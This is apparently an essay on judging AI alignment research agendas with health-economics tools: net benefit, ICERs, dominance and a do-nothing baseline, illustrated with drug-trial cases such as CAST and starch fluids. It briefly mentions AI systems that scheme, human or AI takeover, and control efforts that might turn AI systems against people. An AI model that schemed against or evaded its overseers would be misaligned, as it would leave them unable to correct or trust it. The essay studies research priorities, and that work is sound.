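# Testing whether alignment research agendas do more good than doing nothing

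## Alignment agendas, their possible harms, and the tools health economists use

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry behind it, which predates the field, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. An alignment agenda is a programme of alignment research. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human rating with a set of written principles. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network for the computations that produce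 its behaviour.

Alignment research can also do harm. RLHF made language models less toxic, but it also made them far more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post by the company AE Studio, points out that the leading laboratories all adopted RLHF, probably because they could not compete without it. The post counts this as a benefit, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would see it as a harm. Misuse is a separate worry, since a model that reliably obeys its operator will also obey a malicious one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, though neither paper argues that alignment research should stop.

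So an agenda's net effect may be positive or negative compared with what would happen if nobody pursued it. This do-nothing baseline includes whatever the agenda's researchers and funders would do instead.

### What people in the field think of the odds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the most pessimistic well-known estimate in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Rob Wiblin asked whether a person working on a well-scoped safety project could be 60% confident of helping, with a 40% chance of a neutral or harmful outcome, or whether the split was closer to 51/49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky answered. He expected the figure to fall towards 50% as people learned of more considerations. One of his examples was research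 on detecting and removing scheming in AI systems, which might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or might partly succeed and persuade everyone that the problem was solved.

Karnofsky's 51/49 remark was about one person choosing one project, judged by its effects on the whole long-run future, over billions of years. He agreed that something like 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope shrinks. When Wiblin asked about doubling all safety work at once, Karnofsky thought the odds would be better than 51/49, because errors in individual projects partly cancel. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) paraphrases him as seeing a 49% chance that he is making things worse. That does not follow, because the second number in Wiblin's question included projects that change nothing.

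In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) starts from Karnofsky's remark and names eight ways these efforts could do harm. Some concern politics more than research: bad regulation, polarising activism, and a loss of integrity as the field grows and professionalises. The others bear directly on alignment agendas. Safety work can speed up AI progress, and Schmied adds that safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety work can also make companies seem safer than they are. It can make a takeover by humans more likely relative to a takeover by AI, and the human takeover might be worse. Attempts to control AI systems might turn those systems against people, and may wrong the systems if they have moral standing.

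Even so, he puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at about 60%, though he calls the number tentative. The estimate covers the entire field, including governance and activism, so it is little help in judging any single agenda.

Alignment researchers seem less worried, at least about speeding up AI progress. In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some probability of also advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities than they were. Indifference to fast progress cannot explain these answers, because *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that more than 60% of the same group supported pausing AI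 development or slowing it dramatically. AE Studio's interpretation is that capabilities research moves so quickly that alignment research barely speeds it up.

That may be right, but the survey included no question about it. The respondents were volunteers who answered posts on two internet forums, and they were judging a rule that would have restricted their own work. The rule was also crude, because it would have banned everything that might advance capabilities. A researcher can reject such a ban and still believe that some agendas do more harm than good.

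### Cost, effect and dominance

Health economists compare treatments that differ in cost and benefit and sometimes injure patients. They plot each option as a point on a plane, with effect on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. Current practice or doing nothing usually sits at the origin. Options to the right of the origin improve health, and options to the left damage it.

The slope of the line between two options is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost divided by the extra effect. The teaching slides *Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* include an exercise that compares drug combinations for protecting people with HIV from other infections. The exercise measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so fewer is better. Seven of its nine options are enough to show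 the method. TMP-SMX is a common antibiotic combination.

| Option | Cost | DALYs | Extra cost per DALY averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preventive drugs | 40,288 | 9.50 | – |
| TMP-SMX | 44,786 | 6.94 | 1,757 |
| TMP-SMX, azithromycin | 45,944 | 6.46 | 2,413 |
| TMP-SMX, fluconazole | 47,046 | 6.49 | dominated |
| TMP-SMX, azithromycin, fluconazole | 48,596 | 5.90 | 4,736 |
| TMP-SMX, azithromycin, ganciclovir | 56,812 | 5.67 | extendedly dominated |
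| All four drugs | 61,119 | 4.88 | 12,277 |

Each ratio compares an option with the next cheaper one that hasn't been ruled out. An option is ruled out as dominated when another costs no more, achieves at least as much, and is better on at least one of the two. TMP-SMX with fluconazole is dominated because TMP-SMX with azithromycin costs less and averts more illness.

The combination with ganciclovir but no fluconazole can also be ruled out. No single option has both a lower cost and a smaller health loss, but a mixture of two options does. If 65% of patients receive all four drugs and the rest receive TMP-SMX, azithromycin and fluconazole, the average cost is about 56,740 and the average loss is about 5.24 DALYs. Both are lower than the combination's 56,812 and 5.67 in the table. Economists call an option that a mixture beats in this way extendedly dominated.

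Choosing the best option from these ratios requires deciding how much a unit of health is worth. Net benefit includes this value in the calculation. It equals the effect multiplied by the value of a unit of effect, minus the cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that averting a DALY is worth 10,000. Compared with no preventive drugs, which has a net benefit of zero, TMP-SMX alone has a net benefit of 21,102, the combination with azithromycin and fluconazole 27,692, and all four drugs 25,369. The three-drug combination is therefore the best option at this value.

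Every drug in this example helps. The do-nothing row matters more in a second exercise in the slides, which has eight imaginary health programmes, because a programme there can do harm. Programme G costs 40 and destroys 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health). Programme H saves 20 in costs and adds 20 QALYs. Dividing cost by effect gives similar ratios, about −1.3 for G and −1 for H, even though G is the worst programme on the list and H is the only one that pays for itself. The slides discard G because "no program" dominates it, and they warn against reporting negative ratios. Net benefit separates the two clearly, since if a QALY is worth 1 (again an illustration), G scores −70 and H scores +40. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, goes further and argues that health agencies don't need ICERs, because net benefit can serve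 the same purpose. The case for net benefit is even stronger where harm is a real possibility, as with alignment agendas.

### The net effect of an agenda

For an alignment agenda, the effect on the horizontal axis is a change in the risk of catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It has several parts:

N = B − h × t − H

N is the net effect compared with doing nothing, measured in catastrophic risk avoided, for instance in percentage points of probability. B is the safety gain, the risk the agenda removes by making AI systems more trustworthy. Safety research sometimes also makes AI systems more capable in general, which is called a capability spillover or capabilities externality. The middle term covers the risk from the resulting speedup, where t is the number of months by which dangerous capabilities arrive earlier and h is the risk each of those months adds.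 H is all other harms, including misuse and false confidence.

A small difference in timing can change the sign of N. In a made-up example, B is 0.10 percentage points, h is 0.10 points per month and H is 0.02 points. If the agenda brings dangerous capabilities forward by half a month, N is 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.02, or +0.03 points, but if it brings them forward by a whole month, N is −0.02 points. N is zero at 0.8 months, a little over three weeks.

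AE Studio's interpretation of its survey implies that t is close to zero. Nobody has good figures for the other terms either, so any estimate of B is a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast AI development should go, calls the protection provided by a month of safety research its central unknown and notes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard, the monthly chance of catastrophe.

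Whether h is positive or negative is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the usual reason to think it positive: other things equal, faster development lowers the chance of solving the core safety problems in time. In the theoretical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), danger also builds up with every month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, while safety knowledge reduces the danger at all later capability levels. Delay gives research more time but can also prolong the exposure, so whether it lowers risk depends on which effect is larger. If faster progress lowers risk, h is negative, the term −h × t becomes a gain, and a capability spillover counts in the agenda's favour.

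More money may not rescue a doubtful agenda, according to a formal model in Kapelko (2026), *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. In the model, one share of alignment funding speeds up safety learning, and the rest leaks into capabilities. Below a critical leakage share, enough funding lets safety research reach the level it needs before the leading developer deploys. Above that share, no amount of funding does, because the leak shortens the time available faster than the research can use it. The critical share rises when research money buys more safety or when deployment is further off, and it falls when more safety work remains to be done. Kapelko is inconsistent about whether alignment funding can be worse than inaction. He writes that a fund whose whole output leaks is strictly worse than inaction, but later that alignment funding is unconditionally positive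 relative to inaction.

### Harmful, or merely too expensive

The formula leaves out money. If each percentage point of risk avoided is worth v and the agenda costs C, its net benefit is v × N − C, which can fall below zero for two different reasons.

Suppose a point of risk is worth $20 billion and an agenda costs $30 million. If N is +0.001 points, the agenda does $20 million worth of good, for a net loss of $10 million. It is not worth funding at that price, but it would be if a team could do the same work for $15 million. If N is −0.001 points, the agenda does $20 million worth of harm, for a net loss of $50 million. Only this second agenda would leave the world worse off even if volunteers did the work for free, so a funder would do better to refuse it at any price.

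How often the first case arises depends on v, which may be very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the lowest expert estimates of that risk. If that is even roughly right, almost any positive N justifies the cost of the research and almost any negative N is a very large loss, so the decision depends mostly on whether N is positive or negative. However, the 10% figure is for eliminating the whole risk, and does not show which agendas reduce it at all.

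### Whether anyone has done this for alignment agendas

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an evaluation that compares individual alignment agendas with doing nothing and calculates their incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs), dominance or net benefit.

The closest existing tool is a 2023 model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which expresses the value of charitable projects in DALYs averted per $1,000. The model accounts for harm by drawing 150,000 random samples of its inputs, in some of which a project meant to reduce existential risk causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. But it covers only generic projects and relies on assumptions about how likely they are to help or harm. A comment quoted in *Assessment of AI safety agendas* lists the placeholder values for a large AI misalignment project: a 97.3% chance of no effect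 and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it hurts. RLHF and interpretability would receive the same numbers. The commenter also found that the project had a negative value under nearly all of the model's risk-averse methods of weighing outcomes.

Other evaluations address related questions. The Center for AI Safety commissioned cost-effectiveness models of programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) compares two aims of alignment work. An April 2026 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* mentions an analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety. In the same discussion, Claire Zabel suggests that evaluations are scarce partly because AI changes so fast that an estimate soon loses much of its value.

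*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, raises a deeper objection. It expresses doubt that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative without an arbitrary judgement. Rethink Priorities' results lend this some support, since the expected value of its existential-risk projects switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and settled only after billions of samples. Much of that instability comes from not knowing how many people will live in the far future. N avoids that problem because it measures risk, not lives, but it is still subject to the uncertainty about B, h, t and H.

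## Why a ranking without a do-nothing option can favour a harmful agenda

Two recent attempts to rank AI safety research compare the options only with each other. For *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security, hoping to guide investment. Each area's score is its importance multiplied by its tractability, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities scored highest. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals by measuring how often a model chose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred across 92 pairs.

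Neither the survey nor *TASTE* has a way to record that research does harm. In the survey, an area that made catastrophe more likely could at worst get a low score, the same as a useless area. In *TASTE*, one of two harmful proposals would still win. This may not matter for the projects' own aims, but it does if a funder treats a high rank as evidence that the research is worth doing at all.

### Adding the same constant to every effect

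Suppose a panel of experts knows exactly how much better or worse each agenda is than every other. The panel still doesn't know whether any of them helps. Let N_A and N_B be the net effects of two agendas compared with doing nothing, and let k be any number, positive or negative. Then

(N_B + k) − (N_A + k) = N_B − N_A

Adding the same constant k to every agenda's effect leaves all comparisons between agendas unchanged, so no number of these comparisons can reveal k. But a large enough k can change whether an agenda is harmful or beneficial. Incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs) have the same limitation because they divide the difference in cost between two options by the difference in their effects.

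In practice, k could be a harm that all the agendas on a list have in common. If each agenda would bring dangerous capabilities forward by about two weeks, the term h × t in the formula for net effect would be the same for all of them and would not affect their order. Shared errors don't affect the order either. If the panel overestimates every agenda's safety gain by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, but the estimated net effects may all have the wrong sign.

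### Three agendas

The agendas in this table are invented, and a unit of effect is worth 15. The last two columns add 10 to the effect of each agenda.

| Option | Cost | Net effect | Net benefit | Net effect + 10 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | −2 | −40 | +8 | 110 |
| B | 20 | −1 | −35 | +9 | 115 |
| C | 40 | +2 | −10 | +12 | 140 |

Suppose the effects are the original ones and only A and B are on the list. B costs 10 more than A and its effect is 1 unit higher, so its ICER is 10. That is below the funder's threshold of 15, so the funder chooses B, even though B leaves the world more dangerous than doing nothing would.

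When C is added, moving from B to C costs 20 for 3 more units, or about 6.7 per unit, which is cheaper than the 10 per unit for moving from A to B. A mixture of A and C can therefore beat B, so B is extendedly dominated. Compared with A, C costs 30 more for 4 more units, an ICER of 7.5, so C is preferred and looks like better value than B did.

Adding doing nothing to the list changes the result again. A and B cost money and make things worse, so doing nothing dominates both. C is now compared with doing nothing, which gives it an ICER of 40 divided by 2, or 20. That is more than 15, so doing nothing is the best option.

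C is the same in both comparisons. Its ICER was as low as 7.5 because it was compared with A, which does harm. Of the 4 units by which C beat A, 2 came from avoiding that harm, which the funder could have done for free by funding nothing.

The net benefits in the table confirm the result. A and B are harmful, while C does some good but would be worth its cost only if a unit of effect were worth more than 20.

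Net benefit isn't enough by itself. An analyst who measured against A would correctly give B a net benefit of +5 and C +30, but those numbers only mean that B and C are better than A.

In the last two columns, B's ICER over A is still 10 and C's is still 7.5, but every agenda is now well worth funding. Someone who saw only the comparisons among A, B and C could not tell which of the two situations was real.

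A dominated option can still be much better than an undominated one. Paulden (2014), in *Rethinking the methods of cost-effectiveness analysis*, describes one strategy that costs $10,000 and provides 1 QALY, a second that costs $11,000 and provides 101, and a third that costs $11,001 and provides 100.9. The second dominates the third because it costs less and provides more, while nothing dominates the $10,000 strategy. But at $50,000 per QALY, a threshold Paulden gives for Canada, the dominated strategy has a net benefit of about $5.03 million and the $10,000 strategy only $40,000. Similarly, an agenda that ranks just below a better one may still be excellent, unless it also ranks below doing nothing.

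Some governments require a do-nothing option. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, requires officials to include "business as usual" on every shortlist as a benchmark, even if it fails to meet the proposal's objectives. They are told to drop any other option that fails to meet them.

### The WHO's null comparator

Health economists have encountered a milder form of this problem. In *Development of WHO Guidelines on Generalized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Murray, Evans and colleagues (2000) objected to the standard practice of comparing new treatments with whatever a health system already provides. They proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) instead compare all interventions with the same baseline, the null, in which none of the related interventions exists. Their example has eleven interventions in three groups, and a population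 can buy at most one from each group.

| Intervention | Cost | Health gained | Cost per unit of health |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| a2 | 140 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| a3 | 170 | 3 | 56.7 |
| a4 | 190 | 7 | 27.1 |
| b1 | 100 | 12 | 8.3 |
| b2 | 120 | 17 | 7.1 |
| b3 | 150 | 20 | 7.5 |
| c1 | 50 | 22 | 2.3 |
| c2 | 70 | 24.5 | 2.9 |
| c3 | 120 | 29 | 4.1 |
| c4 | 170 | 31 | 5.5 |

One population spends its budget of 170 on a1 and c1 and gets 23 units of health. The budget then grows to 190. An analyst who starts from current practice and looks for the cheapest improvement would replace a1 with a2. That costs 20 and adds 4.5 units, for a total of 27.5.

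If the analyst had started from the do-nothing option, they would have seen that a1 was a bad purchase, at 120 for a single unit. The best use of the original 170 is b2 and c1, which give 39 units. With 190, b2 and c2 give 41.5. The population could have gained more by reallocating the original 170 than it did by adding 20 to a bad allocation.

All eleven interventions improve health, so following the current-practice analysis wastes money but does not harm health. If a1 were harmful, the same method could recommend a replacement that is only slightly less harmful, as it did with agenda B.

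The WHO still uses a null baseline, which removes every intervention for a disease. Bertram, Lauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* that an analyst who starts from current practice instead implicitly assumes that it is efficient. The do-nothing baseline for an alignment agenda removes only that agenda and leaves the rest of the field in place. Both baselines give an analyst a fixed point of comparison outside the list of options.

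Without a common comparator, even the order of the options can be wrong. *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* (Sacristán et al., 2020) describes two hypothetical new treatments for different diseases, each providing 0.8 QALYs. One costs $30,000 and replaces a $12,000 treatment, and the other costs $90,000 and replaces an $88,000 treatment. Both old treatments provide 0.7 QALYs. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratios are therefore $180,000 and $20,000 per QALY, so at a threshold of $50,000 the $90,000 treatment passes and the $30,000 one fails. An evaluator could make the same mistake by comparing a new interpretability method with the previous one, and a new version of RLHF with the previous version.

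Sacristán and colleagues suggest checking such results against a common reference other than the null, such as a highly efficient public health programme. With a reference that costs $5,000 and provides 0.25 QALYs, the ratios become about $45,000 per QALY for the cheap treatment and $155,000 for the expensive one, which puts the two in a sensible order. For alignment agendas, this comparison would show whether an agenda is better or worse than nothing only if someone had already shown that the reference agenda was better than nothing. Otherwise the value of the reference still contains the unknown constant.

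### Comparing everything only with nothing

A ranking has to include doing nothing, but comparing every option only with doing nothing causes a different error. In the WHO example, an analyst might rank all eleven interventions by their average ratios, shown in the last column of the table, and work down the list until the money runs out. The four interventions in group c have the lowest ratios, so the analyst would start with c1, upgrade to c2 and c3, and end at c4, which uses the whole budget of 170 and gives 31 units. Spending the same money on b2 and c1 would give 39 units.

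c4 costs less per unit of benefit than b2 (5.5 versus 7.1), but c1 already provides most of c4's benefit for 50. Moving from c1 to c4 costs another 120 and adds only 9 units, while spending that 120 on b2 adds 17.

Murray and colleagues therefore use the null to choose the first purchase in each group and incremental ratios to choose each later one. Their list begins with c1 at 2.3 and b2 at 7.1, followed by the upgrade from c1 to c2 at 8.0. A budget of 170 covers the first two, and another 20 covers the upgrade.

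Comparing each treatment separately with no treatment also goes wrong when the treatments' benefits overlap. Dakin and Gray (2018), in *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation*, use statins and blood-pressure drugs as an example. Evaluated separately, statins cost £13,541 per QALY and blood-pressure drugs £16,119. Both pass a threshold of £20,000, so a health service would pay for both. But each drug prevents some of the heart attacks and strokes that the other would have prevented, and adding blood-pressure drugs to statins costs £54,760 per extra QALY. Dakin and Gray instead list four options (no treatment, either drug alone, or both) and choose the one with the highest net benefit, which here is statins alone.

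If two alignment agendas catch the same failures, the second would add less value than it would alone. Overlap can also reduce the harm the second adds, because if both agendas would lead to the same capability advance, adding the second may bring that advance forward very little.

### Negative ratios

When agendas are compared with doing nothing, harmful agendas that cost money and beneficial agendas that save money both have negative ratios, like programmes G and H in the earlier exercise. The size of a negative ratio doesn't show which option is better either, even when all the options are good. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse, 2002) gives an example with three treatments, here called X, Y and Z. X adds one year of life and saves $2,000, Y adds two years and saves $2,000, and Z adds two years and saves $1,000. Their ratios are −2,000, −1,000 and −500. Y is clearly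 the best choice, but its ratio is between the other two.

Ratios of cost to effect are least reliable when the effect is close to zero, as it is likely to be when it's unclear whether an agenda helps or harms. For example, if another invented agenda costs 40, its ratio is 4,000 with an effect of +0.01 and −4,000 with an effect of −0.01. If each unit of effect is worth 15, its net benefit barely changes, from −39.85 to −40.15.

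Briggs and colleagues found this problem in data from a Canadian trial of implanted heart defibrillators. Patients with the device lived an estimated 0.23 years longer than patients on a drug, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.57 years, so the device might have shortened lives. The matching limits for the cost per life-year were C$86,800 and −C$408,000, so the "upper" limit was far below the lower one. Net benefit avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the effect.

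### Mixtures of agendas

The argument that ruled out B works only if a funder can buy fractions of A and C. Three quarters of A and one quarter of C would together cost 17.5 and have a net effect of −1, which matches B's effect at a lower cost. The agendas would therefore need to be divisible, which *Ethical Resource Allocation in Policing* defines as being able to run at a smaller or larger scale, with cost and effectiveness changing in proportion.

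Cantor points out in *Cost-effectiveness analysis, extended dominance, and ethics* that mixing treatments in medicine is ethically difficult because patients receive unequal care. It is less clear that a research agenda can be partly carried out, since a quarter of the money for an interpretability tool may produce no tool. Harm may not scale with funding either, because a small project can publish the one finding that speeds up capabilities.

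Whether agendas are divisible matters only when the budget is tight. Without a limit, the funder can ignore the question, because a mixture's net benefit is the weighted average of its parts. The mixture of A and C, for example, scores −32.5, which is worse than C alone. But if the funder has only 25 to spend and can't buy part of C, the choice is again between A and B, and B ranks first unless doing nothing is also an option.

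Murray and colleagues doubt that this problem is serious in a real health system, where each intervention is a small part of the budget. A funder that supports only a handful of alignment agendas has less reason to dismiss the problem.

### When a relative ranking is safe

A funder doesn't need to compare every agenda with doing nothing if one agenda on the list is already known to have a positive net benefit, because the top-ranked agenda's net benefit must be at least as high. If the top-ranked agenda costs money, it must also reduce risk, because otherwise its net benefit would be negative.

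In *Appropriateness of strategy comparisons in cost-effectiveness analyses of infant pneumococcal vaccination*, Scheffer, Coffeng and O'Mahony (2023) reviewed 29 economic evaluations and found that 21 left out a relevant alternative without justification. Yet they accepted leaving out "no vaccination", because most of the studies showed that the vaccines were cost-effective in rich countries. Leaving it out was therefore safe only because other researchers had already compared the vaccines with no vaccination. Industry-sponsored studies also left it out much more often (16 of 22) than independent studies did (one of seven).

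The agenda known to be good must reduce risk by enough to justify its cost. C reduces risk, but its net benefit is −10. Suppose the list also includes an agenda D, which costs 1 and has a net effect of −0.5. D's net benefit is −8.5, so it ranks first, ahead of C, even though only D does harm.

The guarantee also covers only the winner, so a funder that supports the top five agendas on a list learns nothing from it about the other four. To find out whether each of those is better or worse than doing nothing, the funder would need to know how far each one's effect falls short of the winner's, and how large the winner's effect is compared with doing nothing. Once the gaps are known, one careful comparison between the winner and doing nothing could settle the question for every agenda on the list, though any error in that comparison would carry over to all of them.

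A relative ranking is most likely to mislead when a budget must be spent. If the funder of A, B and C can't keep its money, C is the right choice, with a loss of 10. If its budget is only 20, the right choice is B, with a loss of 35. The ranking correctly identifies the least bad agenda, and a report could truthfully call B the most cost-effective option. But burning the money would be better than funding B, because the loss would be only 20.

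An analysis can include the real limits on a budget without dropping the null. For example, Murray and colleagues suppose that 100 of the budget of 170 is tied up in health facilities and only 70 can be reallocated. The best affordable combination is then b1 and c2, which produces 36.5 units of health instead of 39. A funder of alignment research could likewise list only the choices it really has, including saving the money for a later year if its rules allow that.

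## What medicine learned from comparing treatments only with each other

In a drug trial, the do-nothing option is usually a placebo, an inert treatment that looks like the real one. Doctors have sometimes adopted harmful treatments because trials compared them only with similar treatments, and sometimes when trials included a placebo but measured the wrong outcome.

### Encainide and flecainide

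After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the extra beats, although nobody had shown that this saved lives. In April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking two of these drugs, encainide or flecainide, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

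The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS) in 1982 to test whether a large trial was feasible. Investigators randomly assigned 502 patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or placebo and followed them for a year. Treatment counted as a success if a patient's extra heartbeats fell by at least 70% and runs of them by more than 90%. *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010), a summary by the American College of Cardiology, gives success rates of 83% for flecainide, 70% for encainide, 66% for moricizine, 52% for imipramine and 37% for placebo. Encainide and flecainide also had fewer adverse effects than the other drugs or placebo.

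In CAPS, more than a third of the placebo group met the target, and 19% had a serious event within a year, such as heart failure, that a doctor could have blamed on a drug. Without that group, the investigators might have thought the drugs caused improvements and illnesses that would have happened anyway.

CAPS was weak because it counted extra beats rather than deaths, which it was too small to measure. The number of extra beats was a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the one people care about.

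The full-scale Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with those whose extra heartbeats a drug suppressed. They randomly assigned these patients, 1,727 of the first 2,309, to either that drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

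| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |

The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They stopped moricizine in August 1991, again because of excess deaths, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. These three drugs had ranked highest in CAPS and placebo lowest, but patients died at a higher rate on the drugs than on placebo. The excess deaths also occurred among patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so failure to suppress the beats cannot explain the deaths.

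CAPS could not have detected this because it had only about 100 patients in each group. At the death rates in CAST, three or four patients would have died in the placebo group and about eight in a group taking encainide or flecainide, a difference that chance could easily produce.

CAST might also have missed the harm if it had compared the drugs only with each other. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The death rate on the drugs was 8.3% in ten months, or about 10% a year. That would have looked unremarkable, because the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva puts normal mortality in the year after a heart attack at 8 to 15%. But the patients in CAST had a lower risk, with one-year mortality of only 3.9% on placebo, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*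 (1991) describes as low compared with earlier studies.

ICH E10, the international guideline on control groups, warns against comparing patients' outcomes with general medical knowledge. The US Food and Drug Administration's edition, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), calls such a comparison "particularly treacherous" because general impressions are so often inaccurate.

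### Starch fluids

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that doctors infuse to restore a patient's blood volume. It is a colloid, like gelatin and albumin, which means it contains large molecules that help keep the fluid in the bloodstream. The main alternative is a crystalloid, a salt solution such as Ringer's acetate.

In heart surgery, researchers mostly compared starch with other colloids. Among studies that measured how much fluid patients needed, *The impact of hydroxyethyl starches in cardiac surgery* found 14 that compared starch with albumin, 12 that compared it with gelatin, and only eight that compared it with a crystalloid. Patients on one class of starch needed less fluid than patients on gelatin or crystalloids. Fluid volume is also a surrogate outcome, so this result made starch look effective without showing that it helped patients.

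Comparisons with crystalloids were more common elsewhere. *Effect of perioperative crystalloid or colloid fluid therapy on hemorrhage, coagulation competence*, a review of fluids in surgery, included 38 comparisons, of which 20 were between starch and a crystalloid and only four between two starches. In trials on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, short follow-up was a bigger problem. *Systematic review of randomized clinical trials on the use of hydroxyethyl starch* (Wiedermann, 2008) found 12 trials with 1,062 patients. Ten observed patients for five days or less, and most measured heart, lung and circulatory function.

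Later trials comparing starch with crystalloids found that starch did harm. In the VISEP trial, septic patients on starch had more kidney failure than patients on Ringer's lactate. The Scandinavian 6S trial compared starch with Ringer's acetate in severe sepsis. Its investigators Haase, Müller and Perner (2013) report in *Debate on HES safety is important, but must be based on facts* that starch was harmful when doctors used it as manufacturers and authorities recommended. In 2013 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending starch's marketing authorisations.

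Chappell and Jacob (2013) objected in *Hydroxyethyl starch* that VISEP enrolled patients only after doctors had stabilised them with starch. The trial therefore tested high doses in patients who no longer needed a colloid, and they thought starch might still help in the first emergency. This limits what VISEP can show about emergency use, but it doesn't account for the kidney failure, because both groups had received the early starch. Haase and colleagues replied that nobody had yet identified a safer way to use starch.

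Trials of gelatin show more clearly what can go wrong when harmful treatments are compared with each other. *Efficacy and safety of gelatin for fluid therapy in hypovolemia* reviewed 72 trials and judged that only 38 had a suitable control fluid. Just six reported kidney failure or dialysis, and five of those compared gelatin with starch. If gelatin had damaged kidneys as badly as starch, those five trials would have found no difference. The estimated relative risk of death on gelatin was 1.02 across all the trials that reported deaths and 1.13 across those with suitable controls, though the interval for the second estimate was 0.88 to 1.46. Hartog, Moeller and colleagues (2016) report in *Sepsis 2016 Agra, India* that gelatin use still rose in parts of the world as regulators restricted starch.

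### Why two harmful treatments can look equivalent

When an existing treatment prevents death or serious harm, giving patients a placebo instead is usually unethical. Researchers may then run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin.

Such a trial needs assay sensitivity, which E10 defines as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial can lose this ability if, for example, patients skip doses or some don't have the disease. These faults make it harder to show that a drug works in a placebo-controlled trial, but they help a new drug pass a non-inferiority trial by making the two drugs look more alike. If 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to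 *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

The FDA has noted in its regulations since 1985 that two drugs may look similar because both worked or because neither did. They may also look similar because both do harm. If two drugs each raised one-year mortality from 4% to 10%, a trial comparing them would find no difference, and a larger or better trial would find the same thing more precisely. Assay sensitivity doesn't help, because there is no difference between the drugs to detect. The harm they share cancels out of the comparison, as the constant k did in the ranking of agendas.

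Even when a new drug clearly beats another drug, E10 accepts the result as evidence that the new drug works only if the other drug is not harmful. Where ethics allow, the guideline prefers a trial with three groups: the new drug, an existing drug and a placebo. Comparing the existing drug with placebo tests whether the trial can detect an effective drug (its assay sensitivity), and comparing the new drug with placebo measures the new drug's effect.

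### How a chain of comparisons can drift

A series of non-inferiority trials can also lead doctors to a useless drug one small loss at a time. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

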